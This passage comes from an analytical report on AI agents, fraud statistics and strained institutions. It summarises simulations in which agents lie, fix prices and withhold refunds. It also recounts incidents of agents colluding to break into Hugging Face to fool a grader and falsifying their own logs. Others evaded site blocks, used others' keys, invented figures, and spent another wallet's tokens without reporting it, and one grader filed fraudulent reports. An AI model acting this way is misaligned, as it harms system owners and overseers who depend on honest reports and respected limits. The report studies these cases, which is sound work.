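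In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. On a test with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing about 16 more cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than 5 points for two less capable models.

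The pattern changed in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a model that works safely in one team will do so in another.

The researchers attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Coders who each wrote one part of the sepsis program were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix it if they discovered that it would miss dying patients. Accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the average gap. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task. An AI model labelled the behaviour and had to support each label with a quotation,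 but it also had information about how each program had performed, which could have influenced its labels.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including giving agents a group chat and having them review each other's work. Even reviews that focused on safety didn't consistently help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what the system had to do to be safe, and give one coder the responsibility and authority to fix any part of it. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent.

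The bank in the invented case could easily have the same problem. It might use nine agents to handle disputes, with one verifying voices, another checking addresses and another restoring accounts. Each could do its job correctly while nobody noticed that the accounts were going to thieves. Putting one agent in charge of the final result would be much cheaper than hiring more investigators. But all the models tested were versions of Claude, so the remedy may not work as well with other models.

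Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a harder situation, in which each agent works for a different person and all the agents need the same limited resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) had examined a related problem and introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can use a shared resource sustainably. GovSim scored payoffs in a game, whereas *Worse Together* gave each agent a user with something at stake.

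In one of the four settings, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25%.

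Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Interference that looks like disorder to the job's owner can therefore improve the total score, which makes it harder to decide what an automated overseer should stop.

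In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to an AI judge whose labels the researchers hadn't checked against human judgments. The researchers don't show that these claims caused the bad results. Another problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. When the researchers blocked checkout until an agent had read all its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without this change.

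Different settings needed different remedies. A team leader helped groups share the computing budget, but giving a leader sole control of checkout did no better than a second attempt. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success at booking urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was better than a single agent serving everyone. These results are encouraging for a company that controls the platform its agents use, but less so for a whole economy, where no one can appoint a leader for every company's agents or make them all read their messages.

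### Agents told to make money

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, is more relevant to fraud in the collapse pathway. Agents compete for a simulated year to earn the most from their vending machines. They buy stock, set prices and email their rivals. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs involving 13 models. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't encourage or prohibit deception.

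The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices. Every run had at least one such email. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and 21% involved collusion. The share of emails that were misaligned ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and a model's skill at making money did not predict its share.

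Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of those cases, the agent had looked at its records within the previous simulated day and still got the facts wrong. The researchers read summaries of the agents' reasoning where it was available and found no confirmed intent to deceive behind those false claims. But 69 emails that looked innocent came with reasoning in which the agent knowingly misrepresented something. A supplier who ships goods after a false report of payment loses money whether the report was a mistake or a lie, but the developer would need a different fix for each.

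Misconduct also spread somewhat between agents. An agent had 65% higher odds of sending a misaligned email if it had recently received one from the same rival. At the average rate, this would raise the chance from 12.6% to about 19%. If the effect lasted for five replies, every three misaligned emails would lead to about one more, so the spread would die out on its own. The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days, although the researchers had expected them to rise. Agents short of stock had 58% higher odds of sending a misaligned email, but this result was less certain because it weakened when other AI models classified the emails.

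Newer models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed no deception, but also earned less. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8 according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

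In a later test, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. (Breaking a price-fixing agreement is dishonest towards the other sellers, but it gives customers a cheaper drink.)

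Opus 5 also ignored customers who asked for refunds. It paid them $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average final balance as $11,182. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost it about $108 a run, or 1% of that balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring the customers. It seems to have withheld refunds because nothing stopped it, rather than because it needed the money.

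Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be correct, because a standard audit and a year of competition put a model in very different situations. Developers who rely only on the audit could miss misconduct that appears when an agent has something to gain. But these agents mostly lied and fixed prices, whereas Karnofsky predicted that AI systems told to make money would rob bank accounts.

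### How much the simulations can establish

Emergence World is the only one of these experiments in which a whole society died out, so its design needs the closest scrutiny. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published figures for only one run of each, which they considered representative, so readers can't tell how much the number of crimes or deaths varied between runs. They acknowledge this limitation and say their results are illustrations, not a ranking of the models.

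They also chose small, cheap models because the simulation was expensive to run. The Grok version did not use extended reasoning before it acted. Developers have since released much more capable models, which would probably be better at remembering to recharge. The uneven results from Vending-Bench make it less clear whether they would also commit fewer crimes.

Crime was unusually easy in the simulated towns. Agents had ready-made tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Their instructions listed punching and intimidating people as ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The intelligence specialist's job description included "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues say they included the tools to create moral dilemmas, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare models. But the rate of 46 crimes a day doesn't show how often agents would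 steal in a setting that didn't suggest it. Estimating that requires records of what deployed agents have done.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest. Tech Monitor notes that the company, which builds AI agents for businesses, argues that they need safeguards based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee what software can do. Such a safeguard could block a tool for stealing credits. It would be less effective against the Claude agents' false claims of poverty, because the agents made them with the same messaging tools used for honest requests.

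The absence of people and established institutions matters more for the collapse pathway. Real towns have banks that reverse payments, insurers, trained investigators and neighbours who remember past fires. They also have criminals who look for weaknesses in those institutions. Leaving them all out could make a simulated society look either more or less fragile than a real one.

### What a replication would need

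The easiest step would be to analyze the logs that Akkil and colleagues have released. Another team could trace every dead agent's credits, thefts and attempts to recharge. This would show how many of the Grok agents died after a robbery and how many had enough credits to survive.

A stronger test would be to rerun the Grok town with the theft tool disabled. If the agents still died within a few days, theft could not have been the main cause. Each version would need perhaps 20 runs, because the outcome of a single run could be due to chance. Other versions could swap the agents' jobs, remove the suggestions of violence from their instructions, and replace the special crime tools with ordinary payments and messages that agents could misuse.

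A replication should also include current models from several developers, and people in at least some of the towns. This would be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their much shorter scenarios once, with teams of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion *tokens* (the small pieces of text that models process).

Researchers could test the enforcement model by giving a town enough investigators to handle ten cases a day, then starting some runs with five crimes and others with fifty. If the model is right, the towns that start with fifty should sometimes stay lawless long after the others have become peaceful. Adding investigators should make that outcome rarer.

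The collapse pathway also needs a test of whether crime slows the repair of faulty AI systems. Researchers could plant a fault in one of the town's AI systems, for example by making the bank's agent return stolen accounts to the thieves. They could then measure how long the residents take to find and replace the faulty system at different levels of crime. If high crime didn't slow them down, the feedback loop at the centre of the scenario would look much less likely.

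## Recorded fraud, theft and misconduct by AI agents

Official records show that people steal tens of billions of dollars a year through fraud, with growing help from AI, and that AI agents have broken into computers, ignored refusals and hidden mistakes. These two problems have had little to do with each other so far, and no published case shows an agent stealing money with any market value.

### Fraud in the United States and Britain

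The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up almost 85% of those losses.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
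| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fivefold in five years, but complaints rose by only 27%, from about 792,000, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. In the enforcement model, offences multiply until there are too few investigators to handle them. The American record mostly shows larger thefts instead, which strain victims more than investigators. Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022, so fraud can grow very quickly without much help from AI.

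The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own complaints, reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up 27.2% (Harris, 2026, *TD Bank*). Victims can complain to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

British figures come from banks rather than victims. UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%. The consumer group Which? reported totals of £1.17 billion for both 2023 (*Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*) and 2024 (*Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*). That would make the 2025 rise 9%, but UK Finance revises its old figures, and its growth rates imply a new 2024 total of about £1.22 billion. Cases rose 11% to a record 4.06 million, Payment Expert (2026) reports, which makes the average loss about £315.

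The British total combines two opposite trends. Losses to *unauthorised* fraud, in which a thief uses someone's card or account without permission, fell 5% to £703 million. Losses to *authorised push payment* fraud, in which the thief persuades the victim to send the money, rose 19% to £576 million. AI that writes and talks well should help most with persuasion, so this split is what one would expect if AI favours attackers when the target is a person. But a single year is weak evidence, and the number of authorised cases had fallen by 20% in 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and warier customers.

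The losses equal about 0.07% of American output (roughly $30 trillion) and 0.04% of British output (roughly £3 trillion). If American losses kept growing by 26% a year and the economy by 5%, losses would reach 1% of output in about 15 years. Sums like these don't directly threaten either economy. The collapse pathway could still begin at this level, because it depends on whether bank staff and investigators can keep up with their cases, and even a £300 theft adds to their workload.

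### How much of it involves AI

The FBI linked about 4% of the 2025 losses to AI. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, these losses came from complaints that mentioned AI, so the figure depends on what victims noticed and reported. It can miss scams whose victims didn't notice the AI, and it can include scams that didn't use any. For example, a victim of a fake AI trading fund might mention AI even if the thieves used none.

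The FBI thinks its count of AI-related losses may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The agency could link only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment scam losses to AI. Total losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. If AI-related losses were $893 million, and thieves could have stolen none of that without AI, then AI explains about a fifth of the rise. If the true figure was five times higher, AI could explain all of it. The count is also new, so there are no earlier figures to compare it with.

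Many victims never report the crime. The FBI says that shame often stops victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, from asking for help. Some companies report a ransomware attack without stating their loss, so the $32 million in recorded ransomware losses is artificially low. Under-reporting mainly lowers the totals, but a change in people's willingness to report would also distort the trend.

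Bank data avoid some of these problems because banks see the payments themselves. However, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money. If failed attempts rose tenfold, bank staff would have far more alerts to deal with, but the number of recorded cases might not change. For the collapse pathway, the lack of data on failed attempts is probably the most serious gap in the British figures.

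Companies that sell fraud detection advertise much steeper growth, sometimes thousands of per cent in a year for deepfakes, but they often don't give the starting number. A company that caught 3 deepfakes one year and 93 the next can truthfully report a 3,000% rise, and some of that rise may come from new customers or a better detector.

Interpol's estimates are less dramatic but also hard to interpret. NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026) reports that the fraud campaigns Interpol tracks have increased by 54% since 2024, and that Interpol considers AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If the best-organised gangs adopted AI first, some or all of that difference in profit could be due to their organisation rather than AI.

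### How AI changes a scam

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud the FBI recorded. A scammer befriends someone, gradually introduces a fake investment, and shows them invented profits until they have sent everything they can. AI can help with each stage, but more with some than others.

Scammers could already find targets easily. In Britain, 70% of authorised scams in 2024 started on websites and social media, according to TechRound. AI mainly removes the language barrier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling* describes a gang that used ChatGPT to write job offers in several languages, promising more than $5 for liking a social media post. The gang sent small payments to people who replied, to win their trust, and then demanded an entrance fee. OpenAI discovered the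 gang because the scammers happened to text one of the company's investigators.

Conversation is the most labour-intensive part of a scam, so AI could save the most labour there. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois built voice agents that carried out test phone scams from start to finish. Protos' *OpenAI tool used to create voice bot that can drain crypto wallets* reports that they succeeded 36% of the time, at an average cost of $0.75 per success, and that most failures were due to errors in transcribing speech. Newer models make fewer of these errors. The tests showed that an agent could complete the steps of a scam, but they did not show how many real people would have believed it. *Eyes on the Prize*, a newsletter from the fraud-detection company ThreatMark, cites a Northeastern University study in which a chatbot was nearly twice as effective as human scammers.

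Criminals seem to be using AI more conservatively than the researchers did. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who studies criminal gangs for TD Bank, showed the software that scam compounds in Southeast Asia buy. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, describes tools that translate messages, suggest replies based on the victim's profile and clone voices. Another program tracks progress with each victim and sets workers daily contact targets, with punishment for those who miss them. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the attacks.

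Forced labour is very cheap, so a gang may have little reason to replace it even with software that works. The thousands of trafficked workers held in the compounds may therefore be only weak evidence that AI can't yet do their jobs. Huber's evidence is also limited to tools that gangs sell to each other, so it is less informative about a small group with no workers that runs its own AI agents.

AI has gone further in impersonation and in defeating identity checks, which often involve no human reviewer. NASCUS's report of the same talk concentrates on synthetic identities, which Huber said can fool even advanced AI defences. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports that he had told another conference in March that criminals could buy everything they needed to beat a bank's identity verification for less than $300, and open an account in under five minutes.

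Moving stolen money still often takes people. In one type of scam, couriers visit victims to collect cash or gold. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about it in 2025, but the average loss was around $430,000. Cryptocurrency requires fewer accomplices, and complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses. The authorities can sometimes freeze these funds. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that $700 million in cryptocurrency was restrained.

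Police can disrupt scams that rely on workers, buildings and couriers by making arrests and raiding premises. A gang that automated the whole process would not have this weakness and could also grow much faster. Each part of such an operation now seems technically possible, but there is no public record of a large one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known misconduct by AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that involve breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the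 evaluation organisation METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how the test generated them. But they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

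The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Over the following week, agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that the agents were targeting the automated systems that evaluate models but did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

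This incident makes it harder to accept Barak's view that one AI system can monitor another with little risk of collusion. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without being asked. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little time left and pressed them to take part in experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the group. Barak could correctly reply that these agents shared a problem and were not monitoring one another, but a monitor running on the same model as the system it watches might well sympathise with that system's problem.

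Many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of the log of their own actions. All the falsifications they saw were small experiments, and the agents' stated reasons for tampering always concerned the scoring program rather than human investigators. Even so, investigators need reliable logs to find the cause of a failure, and these agents had worked out how to falsify theirs.

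OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. This partly supports Karnofsky's argument that AI systems will learn to commit whatever offences their developers fail to detect. Although the finding shows that training rewarded undetected cheating, it isn't evidence that punishment teaches a system to hide its cheating.

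The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they did not cover events after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any details removed that were important to their conclusions.

### Agents that wouldn't take no for an answer

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site had blocked the agent, but it found a way around the blocks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished statistics and internal file names. The portal held no patient histories or bank details, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).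 Australia's government learned of the breach only in September.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its models, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. Several of them involve dishonesty as well as trespass:

- A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct.
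- Asked for earnings figures in a Californian county, a model used someone else's access key without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes to hide its errors from users and make up missing data, as Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, describes.
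- A model calculated a correct answer about the sizes of lakes, but its instructions called for a web source. It uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it.
- On 6 October, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

The grader's case is the most worrying for the collapse scenario because the system that committed the fraud was a safeguard. A bank that used AI to audit its AI phone system could receive a clean report on an audit that never happened. People caught this grader, and there is no evidence yet that the problem is common.

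### Did any agent steal money?

The incident closest to theft of money happened on 26 June, when a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used its funds to pay a network fee it needed to finish a programming task. The funds were test tokens on a practice network and had no market value, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. Nobody has identified the wallet's owner.

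The model's reasoning is more troubling than the loss. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that using worthless tokens was acceptable. It then reported the task as complete without mentioning where the funds came from. A careful person might also have seen little harm in spending the tokens, but would probably have told the client. A model that decides for itself when an owner's permission matters could one day spend real money without permission.

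An experimental agent called ROME used computing power meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions or permission, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Mining converts computing power into money, so this is closer to Ånestrand's self-funding agents than anything OpenAI has published. However, ROME took the computing power from its own developers, and there is no sign that it used any proceeds to keep itself running.

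In most of the other cases, the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task or satisfy a grader. This fits the idea of agents that are misaligned in their means but not their aims, although the Hugging Face agents that put the group ahead of their tasks fit it less well. An agent misaligned only in its means would steal only if stealing helped with its task. Most of the agents in the published cases were answering questions or solving puzzles, for which money is rarely useful, so the absence of theft is weak evidence of how agents would behave if their task were to make money. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations, agents with that task lied to suppliers and fixed prices.

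The published cases are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. OpenAI warns that they are incomplete and don't measure frequency, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI took three months to notice the wallet case, even though the model had done little to cover its tracks, so a better-hidden theft of real money might not have been recorded. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

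People are responsible for nearly all of the financial harm so far, even allowing generously for undetected cases. The public record has no clear example of the feedback loop between crime and AI faults that the collapse pathway depends on. No one has yet reported a case in which an agent's fabricated figures ruined a fraud investigation, or in which fraud stopped a developer from fixing a model.

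### Which defences work

Defences have improved along with attacks. British banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, up from £1.45 billion in 2024. The industry says this was 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal, up from 67p the year before. The 70p figure is correct only for unauthorised fraud. If authorised scams are included, banks stopped about 57p of every £1.

Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%, even though attempts seem to have grown by roughly a tenth, based on the sum of the money that banks stopped and the money that thieves got. AI probably contributed to the fall in losses. Benda (2026) told a US Senate committee that banks have long used AI to spot suspicious transactions and that generative AI is strengthening these tools. But published totals don't separate the effect of AI from that of other security checks, and they rely on the banks' own estimates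 of what they prevented.

Fraud is harder to detect when the customer makes the payment, because the real account holder is logging in from their usual phone. Britain has tried to give banks a stronger reason to look for it. Since October 2024, they have had to refund eligible victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability, so the receiving firm now loses money if it lets a thief open an account. According to Seers, no other country requires this.

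An independent evaluation for the payments regulator found that Britain's policies on these scams reduced fraud by £73 million in the first year of the scheme (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Losses still rose 19% in 2025. They may have risen even more without the rules, or the growth may have come from payments that the rules don't cover. Which? points to sharp increases in two kinds of uncovered payment, international transfers and transfers within the same bank.

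The refund figures give a rough idea of how large the uncovered part is. Banks returned £354 million in 2025, or 61% of all losses to authorised fraud, but 89% of the losses that the rules cover, according to the consultancy Neopay. If the 89% applied throughout 2025, covered losses can't have been much more than £398 million. That would leave at least £178 million, or about 30% of the total, outside the rules. (The 89% is for the scheme's first 15 months, so this is only approximate.)

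Criminals appear to be adapting to the rules. ThreatMark's newsletter cites a report by Which? that they increasingly persuade victims to approve card payments, digital wallet transfers or cryptocurrency purchases, which have weaker protection than bank transfers. Figures for one protected type of payment therefore overstate what the protection achieves, because some of the fraud moves elsewhere. A refund also leaves the thief with the money, so the scheme reduces fraud only to the extent that the cost of refunds pushes banks to prevent it.

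Delaying suspicious payments gives victims time to reconsider and banks time to investigate. There is less evidence that delays reduce losses, and the simulation of Brazil's Pix system suggests that they do little good unless an analyst reviews the payment before the delay ends. Similarly, the FBI's process for recovering stolen transfers depends on victims complaining quickly.

Warning people who are already being deceived may be more useful, particularly in scams that last for months. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Americans reported losing 14 times that amount to these scams in 2025 alone.

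## Are correcting institutions keeping up

British police had fallen far behind fraud before criminals could clone a voice with AI. Courts and scientific archives have come under pressure more recently, and AI probably explains more of that pressure than it does of the police's failure to keep up. AI companies can now fairly quickly switch off a system they run once they notice a problem, but they have been slow to notice problems and to tell anyone else. There is still no clear case of crime overwhelming an institution that would otherwise have corrected an AI system, and the collapse pathway requires many such cases.

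### Fraud and the police

People in England and Wales experienced about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics estimates from its crime survey. Police closed 5,530 fraud offences with a charge that year, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. That is about one charge for every 760 frauds. (Cases take a long time, so many of these charges concern frauds from earlier years.)

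Most fraud reports never reach a detective. Police and two industry bodies recorded 1.2 million frauds. A national unit screened them for viable leads and sent 50,715, or 4%, to local forces. The Home Office attributes this to obstacles that predate AI: fraudsters often work anonymously and from abroad, and leave little physical evidence.

Referrals doubled in a year and charges rose by 49%, but this is weak evidence of a nationwide recovery. London's Metropolitan Police received 89% of the extra referrals, including one very large case, and referrals in the rest of the country rose by 14%.

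Police have long had too few fraud investigators. Fewer than 1% of police personnel worked on fraud in the year to March 2020, according to a National Audit Office report that Which? describes. The Independent reported that an earlier inspection of 11 forces found four with fewer than ten dedicated fraud investigators and one with only two. *New report calls for overhaul of fraud policing* (Jacques, 2025) says that, more recently, three forces had none. The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* says that fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, and that a fraud case now takes more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case. It attributes these problems to growing volumes of digital evidence and outdated law.

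Excluding fraud, the share of crimes with a direct victim that led to a charge fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It then recovered to 7.3% by March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). This suggests that something other than AI had weakened the police generally, and that they regained some strength while AI was spreading. Nobody can yet check whether the charge rate for fraud also recovered, because the Home Office left the fraud chapter out of its 2026 bulletin while police were moving to a new reporting system.

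The new system does seem to handle reports faster. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, says the average time to review a report, decide what to do with it and update the victim fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. For many victims, the update explains why police have closed the case. The force also counted 956 reports in which victims mentioned AI in 2025/26, up from 193 the year before. Victims made about 300,000 reports in 2024/25, so even the higher figure is probably around 0.3% of the total, although, like the FBI's count, it misses cases where victims didn't mention AI.

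In the enforcement model's terms, fraud policing in England and Wales reached saturation years ago. This limits how much further AI can weaken deterrence, because fraudsters already have almost no chance of being charged. It also means that the second step of the chain has happened, for one type of crime in one country, without causing the remaining steps. Fraud rose another 11% in the year to June 2026, to 4.5 million incidents, but the main survey measure of crime was still 14% lower than in 2017, according to the Office for National Statistics.

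Refunds are probably one reason people tolerate this. Victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of the roughly 3 million frauds that cost them money in the year to March 2025. Refunds help a society cope with fraud, but they don't help identify who committed it.

### Court filings and invented precedents

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without a lawyer filed 16.8% of civil cases in American federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of 11%. Its data cover more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those of prisoners. The Decoder reports 41,490 cases filed without a lawyer in 2025, nearly double the average from before generative AI. A second study of the same courts, *The New Pro Se*, analyzed about 2.8 million filings and found almost the same rise, which persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

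AI could be causing this rise by drafting complaints for people who can't afford a lawyer. In support, Shah and Levy point out that filings rose in cases that depend on formulaic documents but not in more complex ones. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they can't prove AI is the cause. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same objection in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He suggests that consumer debt may be driving people to court, and notes that such filings also rose around the Great Recession.

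AI probably caused much of the rise in court filings by people without lawyers. Debt could also explain the growth in consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, but it is a poor explanation for the surge in civil rights complaints. Filings by people without lawyers also rose by only about 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the financial crisis.

Some of these people have good claims that they could never have brought before, so a rise in cases is not in itself a failure. It becomes a problem for correction if judges have to spend their time on false claims. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which someone relied on material that an AI system had invented, usually fake precedents. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill AI (2026). In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating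 Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them from that year, though Charlotin's own page listed 912 when its newest entries dated from November. By either count, the total at least doubled in about a year. Law360 Canada found seven such decisions in Canada in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

Some of this growth must come from judges and lawyers learning to check citations. A few entries may not involve AI. In a Missouri case, the court accepted an audit that traced the false citations to a human source.

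The entries also include only fakes that somebody caught. One of them involves both trends. In Connecticut, a lawyer cited three invented cases against an opponent who had no lawyer, so nobody on the other side could spot them. The judge caught them, fined the lawyer $500, and complained that the time spent checking should have gone to the merits of this case and others. If twice as many litigants represent themselves, courts will have to do more of this checking.

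### Papers and bug reports

Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions doubled in eight years, then almost doubled again in two. At the earlier growth rate, the site would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. Boboris credits AI with part of the increase because it makes some research tasks faster, so some of the extra papers may be good.

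On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 that month. The cap may still have slowed growth, since submissions per day rose by only about 1% from September, compared with a trend of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to tell, and a limit per person can't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting.

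Counts for single fields can mislead. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched for papers in high-energy theoretical physics and found that the January total had apparently risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. A reader then pointed out that the search might have used the date of each paper's latest revision. The total by original submission date rose from 544 to 617, or 13%.

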